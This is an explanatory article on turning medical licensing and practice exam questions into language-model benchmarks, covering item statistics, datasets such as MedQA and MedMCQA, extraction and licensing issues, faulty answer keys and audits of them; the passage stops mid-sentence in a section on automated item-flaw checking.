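# Building language-model benchmarks from medical multiple-choice exams: question quality, source articles and leakage

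## What medical exam questions are and why they test language models

In most countries, doctors must pass written exams before they can practise, and often again before they can call themselves specialists. Many of these exams are largely or entirely multiple-choice. Researchers have copied thousands of the questions into datasets and used them to test large language models. These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. Each dataset serves as a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with recorded answers that anyone can use to score a model and compare it with others. The value of a score depends first of all on the questions.

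### The parts of a question

A short invented example:

> A 61-year-old man wakes at night with severe pain in his right big toe. The joint is red, hot and swollen. He has no fever and does not remember injuring the foot. Two months ago he began taking a thiazide diuretic for high blood pressure. Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?
>
> A. Cellulitis
> B. Gout
> C. Osteoarthritis
> D. Septic arthritis
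> E. Stress fracture

The *stem* is everything before the options, here a patient case followed by the question. The *key* is the option the examiners recorded as correct, here B. The other four are *distractors*, which should be wrong but look plausible.

A distractor can be plausible, or even partly true. An infected joint (D) can look much like the one in the gout question, and a careful doctor would consider it. The *NBME Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021), the manual of the US National Board of Medical Examiners, requires only that experts could rank all the options on a single scale from least to most likely, and would agree on the top one. It also suggests that question writers cover the options and check whether a knowledgeable person could answer from the stem alone. The gout question passes this check, but "Which of the following is true about gout?" would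 fail because the reader could not tell what was being asked without seeing the options.

The example is a *single-best-answer question*, which has exactly one option in its key. In a *multiple-response question*, any number of options may be correct, and the candidate must select all of them. Suppose the examiners had asked which of the following raise the risk of gout: (A) chronic kidney disease, (B) heavy beer drinking, (C) losartan, (D) obesity, (E) thiazide diuretics. The key is A, B, D and E, since losartan is a blood-pressure drug that lowers uric acid. A candidate who selects only A, B and D has not matched the key, though some exams would give partial credit.

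A blind guess is much more likely to be right on a single-best-answer question than on a multiple-response question. With five options, a guess at a single best answer succeeds one time in five. A multiple-response question with five options has 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible sets of at least one option, so a guess at the set succeeds about 3% of the time. A score of 50% is therefore further above chance on a multiple-response exam.

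NBME has stopped using multiple-response questions. Billings and colleagues explain that candidates have to decide how true a statement must be before it counts as true, and that this judgement may have little to do with medicine. Reviewers of such questions quite often change the answer key. French examiners still use the format heavily. In *CareMedEval dataset*, Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues (2025) collected questions in which French students appraise a scientific article. The questions had 2.6 correct options on average, and only 19% had just one.

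### What happens before a question counts

Exam boards check experts' questions before using them to score candidates. According to NBME (2026), which helps to produce the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), measurement specialists and doctors first agree on what an exam should cover. Committees drawn from more than 400 medical teachers and practitioners then write the questions, and committees review them, sometimes over several rounds. *Developing Test Content For the United States Medical Licensing Examination* describes separate groups of writers and reviewers for the USMLE. An approved question first appears unscored on a real exam, and it counts in later exams only if candidates' answers reveal no problems with it. NBME's *Journey of an Item* (2026) adds that committees recheck the question periodically until they retire it.

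These are a board's descriptions of its own work, and they sound somewhat promotional. But a second US board, NBOME, also includes unscored trial questions in its licensing exam for osteopathic physicians. Its *How COMLEX Items are Developed* says that candidates cannot tell which questions are on trial. This matters because people would presumably try less hard on a question they knew was unscored.

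The trial yields two numbers for each question. *Difficulty* is the share of candidates who answer correctly, so a high value means an easy question. (Test specialists also call it the p-value, but it is unrelated to the p-value of a significance test.) *Discrimination* measures whether candidates with high scores on the whole exam do better on the question than those with low scores.

Billings and colleagues work through a question that 74% of all candidates answered correctly. In the top quarter of candidates 90% did so, and in the bottom quarter 60%. The gap of 30 points is already a rough measure of discrimination. The usual measure is a correlation coefficient, which takes in every candidate and runs from −1 to +1. One common version, for a question marked simply right or wrong, is

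r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the difficulty, M₁ and M₀ are the average exam scores of the candidates who got the question right and wrong, and s is the standard deviation of all the exam scores. Suppose the first group averages 72 marks and the second 64.5, with a standard deviation of 10. With p = 0.74, r is 0.75 × 0.44, or 0.33, the same discrimination that the guide gives for its question.

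Neither number is much use alone. In another of the guide's examples, only 2% of candidates chose the key, B, while 76%, including 91% of the strongest quarter, chose C. Discrimination was negative (−0.21). Somebody had almost certainly recorded the wrong letter, though the 2% alone would suggest a very hard question. A third question had 31% correct answers and a discrimination of −0.09, and both strong and weak candidates preferred one particular distractor to the key. That pattern usually means two answers are defensible. Under the guide, the question would not count until an expert had reviewed it.

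Boards and teachers also look at each distractor. *Trusting Your Test Results*, an article for medical educators, recommends replacing any that nobody picks, since they only make the question easier to guess.

### The main datasets

The best-known collection is MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) assembled in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* from exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. A "MedQA score" now usually means a score on the US part, whose test portion has 1,273 questions. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is a larger collection, drawn from India's entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses China's licensing exam, and *EMPEC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses Taiwan's exams for twenty health professions, from physicians to optometrists. French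 collections include CareMedEval and *FrenchMedMCQA* (Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues, 2023), which consists of pharmacy questions.

Two newer question sets were designed to be hard. *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses questions selected for difficulty, mostly from US licensing and specialist exams, and gives the text-only ones ten options each. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) enlarges an existing collection of Polish state exams and rewrites many of its questions into harder forms.

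*PubMedQA* often appears beside these exam datasets, but it is built from research articles. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) took articles whose titles are questions, removed the conclusion from each abstract, and asked for a yes, no or maybe answer.

| Dataset | Built by | Country | Questions | Format | Article attached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Jin and colleagues | None (research articles) | 1,000 with expert labels | Yes, no or maybe | Abstract, minus conclusion |
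| MedQA | Jin and colleagues | US, mainland China, Taiwan | 61,097 (US: 12,723) | Single-best-answer, 4 options | No |
| MedMCQA | Pal and colleagues | India | 193,155 | Single-best-answer, 4 options | No |
| FrenchMedMCQA | Labrak and colleagues | France | 3,105 | 1,080 single-best-answer, 2,025 multiple-response; 5 options | No |
| CMExam | Liu and colleagues | China | 68,119 | 65,950 single-best-answer, 2,169 multiple-response; 5 options | No |
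| MedXpertQA | Zuo and colleagues | Mainly US | 4,460 | Single-best-answer; 10 options (text) or 5 (images) | No |
| EMPEC | Luo and colleagues | Taiwan | 157,803 | Single-best-answer, 4 options | No |
| CareMedEval | Bonzi and colleagues | France | 534 | Mostly multiple-response, 5 options | Yes, 37 full articles |
| Polish exams | Lasik and colleagues | Poland | 38,431 | Single-best-answer, 5 options | No |

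The Polish total includes 6,347 English versions of questions from the medical and dental finals, which leaves 32,084 in Polish.

Nearly all these datasets lack statistics on how candidates answered. A typical entry contains the stem, the options, the key and perhaps an explanation. Bonzi and colleagues point out that the results of the French article exams are not public at all. Without such statistics, nobody can check whether the best candidates also missed a MedQA question that a model got wrong. Even if somebody found the original figures, they would not quite apply to the US questions, because Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option from each.

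There are two partial exceptions. Liu and colleagues kept the share of people who had answered each CMExam question correctly, and sorted their test questions into five levels of difficulty. Zuo and colleagues removed easy questions based on how people's answers were spread over the options. Both cases cover difficulty but not discrimination, which also requires each person's score on the whole exam. Without a measure of discrimination, a filter for hard questions will also tend to keep questions with a wrong answer key. Zuo and colleagues had licensed physicians review the remaining questions and correct the errors they found.

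### Why developers use exams

Good medical questions are slow and expensive to write, and exam boards have already paid for that work. Luo and colleagues find official exams attractive because national institutions endorse the questions and experts have scrutinised them. This argument is sound for official papers but weaker for MedQA, which mixes real exam questions with mock-test questions that presumably no exam board ever trialled. Luo and colleagues also complain that the makers of most medical benchmarks cannot trace their questions to an authoritative source.

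Marking multiple-choice answers also takes no expert time, because a program can compare the model's letter with the key. The program can still make mistakes. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks in *Medmarks*, and the first version of their marking program rejected some correct answers because they were phrased in an unexpected way. Free-text answers are much harder to mark. Lasik and colleagues had medical experts judge several hundred of them and compared the verdicts with those of a language model. Agreement was 0.649 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, which is respectable but not high enough for the model to replace the experts.

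Medical exams also have pass marks for human candidates, which make a model's score of, say, 70% easier to interpret. The pass mark is 56% in the Polish final medical exam and 60% in the Polish specialist exams. *OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts the US threshold at about 60%. French students need 14 out of 20 in the group of exams that includes the article questions.

But a pass mark is a minimum, and examiners set it for people who have also spent years on hospital wards. Other human scores are much higher: people who answered the CMExam questions averaged 71.6%, and the top candidates in the Indian exams behind MedMCQA score about 90%. A claim that a model has reached "human level" on an exam could refer to any of these scores.

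### Where scores stand in 2026

In 2020, the best system that Jin and colleagues tried on the US part of MedQA answered 36.7% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In the final ranking on Vals AI's public leaderboard, *MedQA* (2026), dated 16 April, OpenAI's o1 came first with 96.52%, followed by GPT 5.1 with 96.38% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.37%. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as *saturated*, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish good models from one another.

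The leader, o1, is a model from 2024, and none of its successors scores higher. Vals AI drew a sample of 2,000 questions from MedQA, so the gap between first and third place would be about three questions. Differences in how people run the test can easily change a score by more than that. For example, o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, scores 93.01% on this leaderboard, while Zuo and colleagues quote 96% for it from another group's evaluation.

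Vals AI no longer tests new releases on MedQA, so it has no scores for models released after April. The newest comparable figure comes from Bi and colleagues, who in November 2026 reported 97% on USMLE questions for DeepSeek-R1-70B, a model anyone can download and run. Their English section has only 453 questions, some on kidney disease and from another source, so its half-point lead over o1 amounts to about two questions. The result is better evidence that freely available models have caught up on this kind of question than that any model has set a new record.

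Other exam sets leave more room for models to improve. Average accuracy across all the models that Warner and colleagues tested, many of them small, was 78.4% on MedQA, 65.6% on MedMCQA and just under 24% on MedXpertQA. These averages indicate which sets are hard, but they understate what the best models can do.

Medical knowledge, leakage and answer cues could all help explain a score of 96.5%. *Leakage* is any route by which test questions, keys or source articles reach a model before or during the test. Vals AI warns that MedQA has been public since 2020 and may have been in the models' training data. Human candidates can also see questions in advance, and Billings and colleagues advise checking for this if a question's difficulty suddenly shifts. An *answer cue* is a feature of an option's wording, length, grammar or position that points to the key without medical knowledge. For example,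 if a stem mentions bone pain and only one option begins with "osteo-", a candidate with no medical training can make a good guess.

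## Turning exam papers into a dataset

Dataset builders find exam questions, copy them into a uniform format, discard the unusable ones, label the rest and release them. Something can go missing at each step, and later users usually cannot tell what.

### Where the questions come from

Jin and colleagues copied the US part of MedQA from three study websites: Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio. Most of it is probably practice material, though people often describe it as USMLE questions. Real USMLE questions are confidential, and AMBOSS calls its own exam questions "fictitious" in its *Website Terms Policies and Conditions v2*.

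Later papers tend to omit this detail. Warner and colleagues describe MedQA as built from medical licensing exams. Luo and colleagues give its source as textbooks, but Jin and colleagues supplied those as reading material to help models find answers.

A practice question can be as good as a real exam question, and a team of medical professionals writes and updates AMBOSS's content (AMBOSS, 2025). But no exam board set a pass mark for this mix of questions, so the USMLE threshold does not really apply to it.

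MedMCQA also relies on practice material, but only for training models. Pal and colleagues took these 182,822 questions, about 95% of the dataset, from mock tests on websites and in books. The test questions come from past papers of one Indian entrance exam, and the questions for checking a model during development come from another.

The Polish questions come from Poland's Medical Examination Center, which writes the exams and posts past papers with answer keys, and from the Supreme Medical Chamber, which hosts some papers missing from the Center's site. Grzybowski, Pokrywka and colleagues (2024) assembled the first large collection in *Polish-English medical knowledge transfer*, and Lasik and colleagues later enlarged the collection. Grzybowski and colleagues could not find the medical and dental finals from spring 2016 to autumn 2020 in the official archives.

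CMExam and EMPEC both consist of licensing-exam questions with added labels, but a reader can trace only EMPEC's questions to their origin. Liu and colleagues say they collected CMExam's past papers "from the Internet". The questions came with the share of people who answered each one correctly, which suggests that the source was a practice website rather than an exam board. Luo and colleagues downloaded EMPEC's questions from Taiwan's Ministry of Examination, linked each one to its original release and recorded when it came out.

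MedQA's Taiwanese part came from the same government site, so the two datasets may well share some questions for physicians. Anyone who trains a model on one and tests it on the other should check for overlap.

### Extracting the text

Web pages are the easier source because their code marks which text is the question and which is the answer. Even so, Grzybowski and colleagues needed several days to download the Polish quizzes from a slow server. They also had to delete many empty pages, because the site's menus offered combinations of year and specialty for which no exam existed.

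PDFs are harder to parse. In the Polish files, the options may run across the page, down the page or through a table whose columns the candidate must match. The answer keys are in separate files, and a program must match them to the questions by number. If it pairs them by position and misses question 17, every later question gets its neighbour's key. An X in place of an answer letter means the examiners annulled the question because it no longer fits current medical knowledge.

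Some PDFs contain only images of pages, so a dataset maker needs optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the text. OCR mistakes can be small but medically serious. If OCR loses a superscript, a platelet count of 250 × 10⁹ per litre becomes 250 × 109, and if it reads μg as mg, a dose becomes a thousand times larger. Grzybowski and colleagues left out 212 scanned exams from 2021 and 2022 rather than use OCR, and Lasik and colleagues discarded two editions of the pharmacy exam after finding OCR errors. Leaving these exams out seems right because such errors are hard to spot among thousands of questions, but it reduces coverage.

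The stem can also lose its beginning when an exam prints one patient case above several questions. A program that splits the page at each question number will attach the case only to the first question. Luo and colleagues copied the case into every question that depended on it.

### Choosing what to leave out

Makers of text-only datasets usually drop questions with images, which presumably leaves fewer questions on subjects such as radiology and dermatology. On the Polish quiz site, the page's code shows where an image is. Pal and colleagues also removed questions containing certain words, including "graph", "map" and "equation". They do not say whether they matched only whole words. If they did not, the search for "graph" would also have removed every question that mentions a radiograph or an angiography, even where the stem describes the findings in full. Liu and colleagues discarded 29%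 of the 96,161 questions they had collected when they filtered out images, tables and duplicates.

Whether to keep questions specific to one country depends on the benchmark's purpose. Pal and colleagues removed questions containing the word "India". Luo and colleagues removed whole subjects, such as pharmaceutical regulation, because the answers apply only in Taiwan. Removing local questions makes sense for comparing models' general medical knowledge, but less sense for judging whether a model could help a pharmacist in Taipei, who has to know those rules. Lasik and colleagues argue for benchmarks grounded in local practice, and the Polish medical final includes questions on medical law and certification.

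Exam boards reuse questions, so a collection of many exam papers will contain repeats. Since 2022, 70% of each Polish medical final has come from a public pool of 2,870 questions. In Grzybowski and colleagues' collection, the 4,312 usable and 88 rejected questions from this exam add up to exactly 22 papers of 200, so they apparently removed no repeats. Lasik and colleagues' version covers 26 papers but has only 416 more questions, although the four extra papers would contain 800. The most likely explanation is that they removed the repeats. Repeats affect a model's score because each copy of a question is counted separately.

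Some benchmark builders edit the questions they keep. Pal and colleagues corrected MedMCQA with Grammarly, a proofreading program, under human supervision. This probably made the questions easier to read, but it may also have changed their wording, which would make copies of the originals harder to find with an exact-text search.

Jin and colleagues shuffled the options in the US and mainland Chinese parts of MedQA. This is harmless when the options are five diseases, but some options in the Polish exams read "answers C and D are correct", and shuffling can make those letters refer to the wrong answers.

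### What a record should contain

The record below is for an invented question. It has the fields another researcher would need to check and reuse the question.

| Field | Entry | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 2019-spring-041 | Reporting an error in one particular question |
| Exam date | 16 March 2019 | Judging the key by the medicine of its time |
| Publication date | 2 April 2019 | Finding questions that appeared after a model's training |
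| Source address | Web addresses of the question paper and answer file; page 9, question 41 | Checking the text and key; finding overlap with other datasets |
| Stem | According to the US Preventive Services Task Force, at what age should adults at average risk begin screening for bowel cancer? | Asking the question as candidates saw it |
| Options | A. 40; B. 45; C. 50; D. 55; E. 60 (original order) | Comparing models' mistakes with candidates' mistakes |
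| Key | C; not annulled | Scoring by program |
| Explanation | The task force's 2016 guidance recommends screening from age 50 to 75. | Finding out why a key is wrong or out of date |
| Figure required | No | Setting aside questions that a text-only model cannot answer |
| Subject | Preventive medicine | Reporting a separate score for each field |
| Language | English (original) | Separating translation errors from medical ones |
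| Reuse terms | Free to copy if the exam board is named | Knowing whether one may publish a changed version |
| Version | 2 (1 June 2021): marked as out of date | Comparing models on identical questions |

In May 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered the starting age for colorectal cancer screening from 50 to 45. A model that now answers 45 to a question written before the change is correct but will be scored as wrong under the original key. A researcher who has the exam date and the explanation can quickly find the cause, but one who has only the stem, options and key will probably count it as the model's mistake.

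Existing datasets fill in some of these fields. Luo and colleagues recorded release times, so they could select 3,497 questions from 2024 exams to test models trained earlier. CMExam has explanations for 85% of its questions. MedMCQA has fields for explanations and subjects, but *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) lists the subject of 682 of the 6,150 test questions (11%) as "Unknown".

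Version numbers are worth reporting, since even a dataset's name can be ambiguous. Pal and colleagues compare MedMCQA with a "MedQA" of 270,000 questions, which is an older, unreleased Chinese collection, not the MedQA of Jin and colleagues.

Labels that the exam board did not supply take a lot of work to add. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, propose labels for CMExam's test questions, including the disease group, the hospital department and the skill being tested. Two medical professionals then checked them. This saves a lot of time, but a tired checker may accept a label that is plausible but wrong, and GPT-4 itself answered only 61.6% of the CMExam questions correctly. About a third of the test questions have no disease group because they did not fit the international classification the team used.

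Candidates' answers would be an especially valuable addition. The Polish exam centre has published every candidate's answer to every question in specialist exams since autumn 2006, with candidates identified by code number. Anyone could use these answers to calculate each question's difficulty and discrimination, which nearly all the datasets lack. Grzybowski and colleagues instead used the published results to compare models' total scores with those of 29,450 doctors and dentists.

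### Splitting and translating

Most benchmark makers divide their questions into a training portion, which others may use to improve a model, and a test portion for scoring it. Jin et al. and Liu et al. split theirs at random, using 80% of the questions for training and 10% for the test. But a random split can put one version of a question in the training portion and another in the test portion, so a model gets credit for answering a question it was trained on in another form.

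Pal and colleagues therefore split MedMCQA by exam, and also excluded test and development questions that were too similar to another question. They used the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. A common way to convert a distance d between texts of length m and n into a similarity is

similarity = 1 − d / max(m, n)

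The similarity limit of 0.9 is a crude rule. Changing "most common cause" to "least common cause" takes three edits, so two versions of a 60-character question would be about 0.95 similar despite having different answers, and the rule would throw out a good test question. A thoroughly reworded copy of a training question could score well below 0.9 and stay in the test set.

Translation makes a dataset useful to more people, but it can change a model's score. Grzybowski and colleagues tested models on 13 Polish medical finals in Polish and English. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 51% in Polish and 65% in English, and passed one exam in Polish but all 13 in English. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored about one percentage point higher in Polish. A weak model's score on the English version would therefore poorly predict its performance on Polish questions.

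The English in that comparison came from experts at the exam centre, who translate the papers for foreign candidates. One of the published examples still uses "obturative" lung disease instead of the usual English term, "obstructive". Luo and colleagues used GPT-4 to translate EMPEC's 8,000 test questions. They report that a doctoral-level medical student checked 800 of the translations and found no errors, but they also say in the paper that no expert examined the translations. A language field should record who translated each question and who checked it.

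### Who owns the questions

US exam boards guard their questions closely because they reuse them in later exams, and a question that candidates can look up no longer measures their knowledge well. NBME's *Support team* page describes exam materials as confidential, copyrighted property and forbids people to reproduce them without written consent, even from memory. USMLE's *Policies and Procedures Regarding Irregular Behavior* (2025) prohibits posting or discussing exam content on any website or app.

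The rules are looser for material that the boards publish themselves. USMLE's *Privacy Policy* lets people copy documents from its website for noncommercial, educational and scientific purposes, but not modify them. A researcher who shuffled the answer options or deleted one would apparently need further permission.

The current terms of AMBOSS, a commercial question bank, reserve all rights in its content and forbid users to share their passwords. Copying its questions into a public dataset would normally require permission or a legal exception. Jin and colleagues, who describe their sources as freely accessible online, cited *fair use*, a US doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent, as their reason for shuffling the options and deleting one. It is uncertain whether a court would consider the result fair use, since the question stem, the correct answer and most of the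 wrong options remain.

A licence on the finished dataset does not settle whether the questions can be reused either. MedMCQA carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows people to modify and sell what it covers. But nobody can license rights they do not hold, and most of MedMCQA's questions came from other people's websites and books. A company that wants to build a product on them would be wise to find out who wrote the questions.

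Official exam papers are much safer to reuse. Luo and colleagues state that reuse of the Taiwanese questions is encouraged as long as the source is cited. The Polish exam centre publishes its past papers, and Lasik and colleagues obtained permission from the makers of the earlier dataset and credited both them and the centre. Free access doesn't necessarily include permission to republish, so a dataset should still state the terms of reuse.

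Public datasets therefore tend to draw on exams whose boards are willing to release their questions. The most thoroughly trialled questions, such as those on the real USMLE, are the hardest to obtain. Jin and colleagues mention an earlier project on US questions that made only 454 of them public.

Researchers can also work with the owner of the exam questions. In *Generalist large language models in a specialized world*, Buonocore, Russo and colleagues (2026) released 10,963 previously unpublished questions from Italian medical exams. Experts at CINECA, a consortium of Italian universities and public bodies, wrote the questions, and CINECA staff took part in the study. Users must accept conditions meant to keep the questions out of training data before downloading them. Working with the owner settles the question of consent, but the protection against leakage depends on every user following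 the conditions.

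## Wrong keys, missing figures and badly written questions

A marking program counts a model as wrong whenever the model's answer differs from the key. The model usually is wrong, but some keys are mistaken or out of date, and some stems lack information needed to answer the question. The best models now miss only about fifty of MedQA's 1,273 US test questions, so a few dozen faulty questions could account for many of those misses.

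### The questions that o1 missed

Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, investigated the mistakes OpenAI's o1-preview made on MedQA. The model answered 1,210 questions correctly and missed 63. The researchers found each missed question on the study website it came from and compared the current version with MedQA's copy. Fourteen questions had lost a figure needed to answer them. Another 12 were ambiguous, and the websites had since rewritten them. The researchers treated the remaining 37 as real errors by the model.

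Some missing figures are easy to spot because the stem mentions them, but other stems give no sign that there was a figure. In one question, a 43-year-old woman has heartburn, hands that hurt in winter and a chronic cough that she attributes to smoking. The candidate must explain the heartburn. The original question included a chest scan showing scarred lungs, which points towards scleroderma, a disease that also damages the oesophagus. Without the scan, she could easily be a smoker with ordinary reflux. A filter that searches for words such as "figure" or "photograph" would not remove this question.

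The ambiguous questions are subtler. In one, a three-month-old girl coughs and struggles to breathe while feeding. She is listless but has never turned blue, and she has a heart murmur that suggests a hole between the two lower chambers. The candidate must choose the abnormality associated with the cause from a deletion on chromosome 22, a deletion on chromosome 7, exposure to lithium in the womb and exposure to alcohol in the womb. The key is the chromosome 22 deletion, which causes DiGeorge syndrome. But children whose mothers drank during pregnancy often have such holes too, and nothing in MedQA's version rules this out. The website later added that the girl shows tetany, a muscle spasm, when someone takes her blood pressure. Tetany is a sign of low calcium, which is typical of DiGeorge syndrome but not of alcohol exposure.

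Another of the 12 concerns a 78-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease and bacteria in her urine. The keyed answer is no treatment, because she has no symptoms of an infection. In MedQA's version, her daughter says she has trouble finding her keys and purse, which a careful reader might take for new confusion caused by an infection. The rewritten stem makes clear that these are continuing symptoms of her dementia.

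In both cases the key was right for the patient the writer had in mind, and the error was in the stem. The websites fixed their questions, but MedQA still has the old text. Liu, Liu and Wright could not repeat this comparison for MedMCQA, which has no single maintained source.

Neither o1 nor the later o3-mini flagged a missing figure or an ambiguity in any of the 26 faulty questions. GPT-5.2 Pro, a newer OpenAI model, flagged problems in only six. A grading program that only compares answer letters would give no credit for flagging a faulty question.

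### Why checking only the misses is misleading

Removing the 26 faulty questions raises o1's score from 95.1% to 97.0% (1,210 of 1,247). The score had to rise because o1 had missed all 26. The auditors did not check the 1,210 questions that o1 got right, and some of them presumably have the same faults. A model can still choose the keyed answer to a faulty question by guessing, by using other hints in the stem or by remembering the question from its training data.

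Suppose o1 gets a share q of all faulty questions right. The number of faulty questions, N, then follows from the 26 it missed:

N = 26 / (1 − q)

The 26 flawed questions that the audit found, 2% of the test, are a minimum. If o1 only guesses among four options on flawed questions, the test has about 35 of them. If o1 gets half of them right, there are 52. If it gets 80% right, there are 130, about a tenth of the test.

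The corrected score barely depends on which of these is true. With 130 faulty questions, o1 would have answered 104 of them correctly, and removing all 130 would leave it with 1,106 out of 1,143, or 96.8%. Comparisons between models are more of a problem. A second model that also missed 63 questions but got 13 of these 26 right would score 1,197 out of 1,247 on the reduced test, or 96.0%. It would have tied with o1 on the full test but would now be a full point behind, only because the audit started from o1's mistakes.

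Some of the 37 "real errors" may also have wrong keys. These questions have no missing figure and no later correction on the website, but they could still include wrong keys that nobody has reported. Among other models, o3-mini matched the key on 49% of the 37 questions, GPT-4.5 on 41% and DeepSeek-R1 on 38%. Guessing would match about 25%, so many of the keys are probably correct.

### What clinicians found

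For the Medmarks suite, Warner and colleagues asked a practising physician to review samples from four datasets, including MedQA and MedMCQA. Many questions failed the physician's checks, which covered whether the question was clear and contained enough information, and whether the options were correct and clinically appropriate.

The errors in the MedMCQA examples look like copying accidents. One question asks for the correct blade angle for cleaning the roots of teeth, but its four options are only the letters A, B, C and D. Another begins "Sho structured primi gravida", presumably a garbled "short-statured primigravida" (a short woman in her first pregnancy). A third asks for the concentration of tropicamide, a drug in eye drops, and offers 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 without units. Tropicamide drops commonly come in a 1% strength, so the options were probably 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% before a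 program converted them to decimals. A strong model may well guess what these questions meant, and its score would then partly measure skill at repairing damaged text.

One reviewer can produce convincing examples, but nobody can tell how often a second reviewer would agree. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used two reviewers in *FindTheFlaws*. They selected 319 MedQA questions that were hard for a version of GPT-4, which had missed 255 of them. Two clinicians then answered each question without seeing the key. The first was always the same medical resident, who had passed a British postgraduate exam, and the second came from a pool of nine doctors, mostly British general practitioners. The clinicians could look things up, and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. On 97 questions (30%), neither clinician gave the answer in the key.

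Recchia and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: both clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or the clinicians followed British practice while the key assumed American practice. National differences can change an answer. For example, routine breast screening starts at 40 under the US task force's guidance but at 50 in the UK.

The first clinician agreed with the key on 52% of the questions and the second on about 54%. If their disagreements with the key were unrelated, both would disagree with it on roughly 22% of the questions (0.48 × 0.46), or about 70. In fact, both disagreed with it on 97. Something that affected both clinicians probably explains the other 27 or so. It could be a wrong key, but it could also be their British training or the difficulty of some questions.

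GPT-4 could also have caused some of the clinicians' disagreement with the key. They could see the model's long answer, which they had been asked to criticise, and according to the key it was wrong four times out of five. For the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues warned them that the model did badly on this set. The first clinician's agreement with the key then rose from 46% to 58%, while the second clinicians' agreement hardly changed. The share of questions on which neither reached the key fell from 37% to 25%. This share is a poor estimate of how many keys are wrong, because it changed so much with the instructions and because the questions were unusually hard.

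### A model as the auditor

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedBullets, a newer set of practice cases for US exams. All twelve models disagreed with the key on 107 of them, and on 94 of those, at least eight models chose the same answer. For example, one PubMedQA question is whether the Barthel index, which measures how well a patient manages everyday tasks, is an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke on its own. The key is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no".

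This kind of agreement suggests a bad key, but models trained on much the same web text can also make the same mistake. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore had another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, audit the keys. They gave it the 107 questions, another 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve had answered correctly. The auditor saw the questions in mixed order, without any model's answers. It chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then checked every objection, and 125 of the 136 objections stood.

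| Questions | Audited | Doubtful | Wrong key | Outdated key | Second defensible answer | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 (61%) | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| Four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 (13%) | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models got right | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the doubtful questions are unclear or have more than one reasonable answer. Only 22 have a plainly wrong key, and three have an outdated one. Outdated keys may be that rare in these datasets, but a model trained on years of older medical text may also miss some of them.

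Including 60 questions that every model got right makes this audit better than one that checks only the misses. Even so, if 5% of such questions were faulty, a random sample of 60 would contain no faulty ones about one time in twenty. At that rate, about 70 of the 1,448 questions that all twelve models got right could still be faulty. The auditor is also a language model, and it might well accept a wrong key for the same reason the other twelve did. Another 1,076 questions fell outside all three groups and were not audited.

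Removing the 125 doubtful questions raised every model's score by two to three points. The order of the models stayed the same, except that two DeepSeek models that had been tied ended up 0.3 points apart. Removing the 65 questions in the first row could not change the order, because every model had missed them. Only removing the 60 in the second row could, and they are about 2% of the whole set. The result is still useful for someone choosing between models, but no clinician has yet judged the 125 questions.

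The audit is more worrying for benchmarks made of questions that models fail. *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) collected 862 questions from eight medical datasets, keeping only those that fewer than half of its test models answered correctly. GPT-4o scored 88.2% on the full MedQA set and 32.2% on its hard subset. Such a filter also lets faulty questions through, and judging by Nananukul and Kejriwal's 61%, these can be common among the hardest questions.

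Shao and colleagues had four medical students rate 180 questions, and the hard ones needed more steps of reasoning. But rating how much thought a question requires doesn't check whether its answer key is correct. A question with two defensible answers might seem to require a lot of thought.

### Flaws in the writing

A question can have a correct key and still be badly written. An *item-writing flaw* breaks a rule that educators use to write clear and fair questions. Tarrant and colleagues published a widely used rubric of 19 such rules in 2006. Under these rules, the stem should state the question clearly, and every option should fit it grammatically. The options should consist of one right answer and plausible distractors, without vague words such as "mostly". Numerical options should be in order, and writers should avoid "none of the above".

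The physician who reviewed samples for Medmarks found a MedMCQA question that breaks several of these rules. Its stem, "HIV can", is not a specific question. The options include "Cross blood-brain barrier", "RNA virus" and "Thermostable". Only the first completes the sentence grammatically, so a candidate who knows no virology has a reason to choose it.

Checking thousands of questions against 19 rules by hand would take a very long time, so *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as judges. For each question, a judge receives 19 prompts, one per rule. Each prompt gives the rule's name, its definition, three questions that break it and three that do not. The judge returns a verdict with an explanation. The toolkit also looks for answer cues and for copies of questions on the web.

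To see whether the judges could be trusted, Balepur and colleagues compared them with people. One researcher labelled 3,419 pairs of a question and a rule from existing benchmarks, and a second relabelled some of them, agreeing more than 80% of the time. There were also 4,123 existing labels on questions that educators had written for students. The comparison uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

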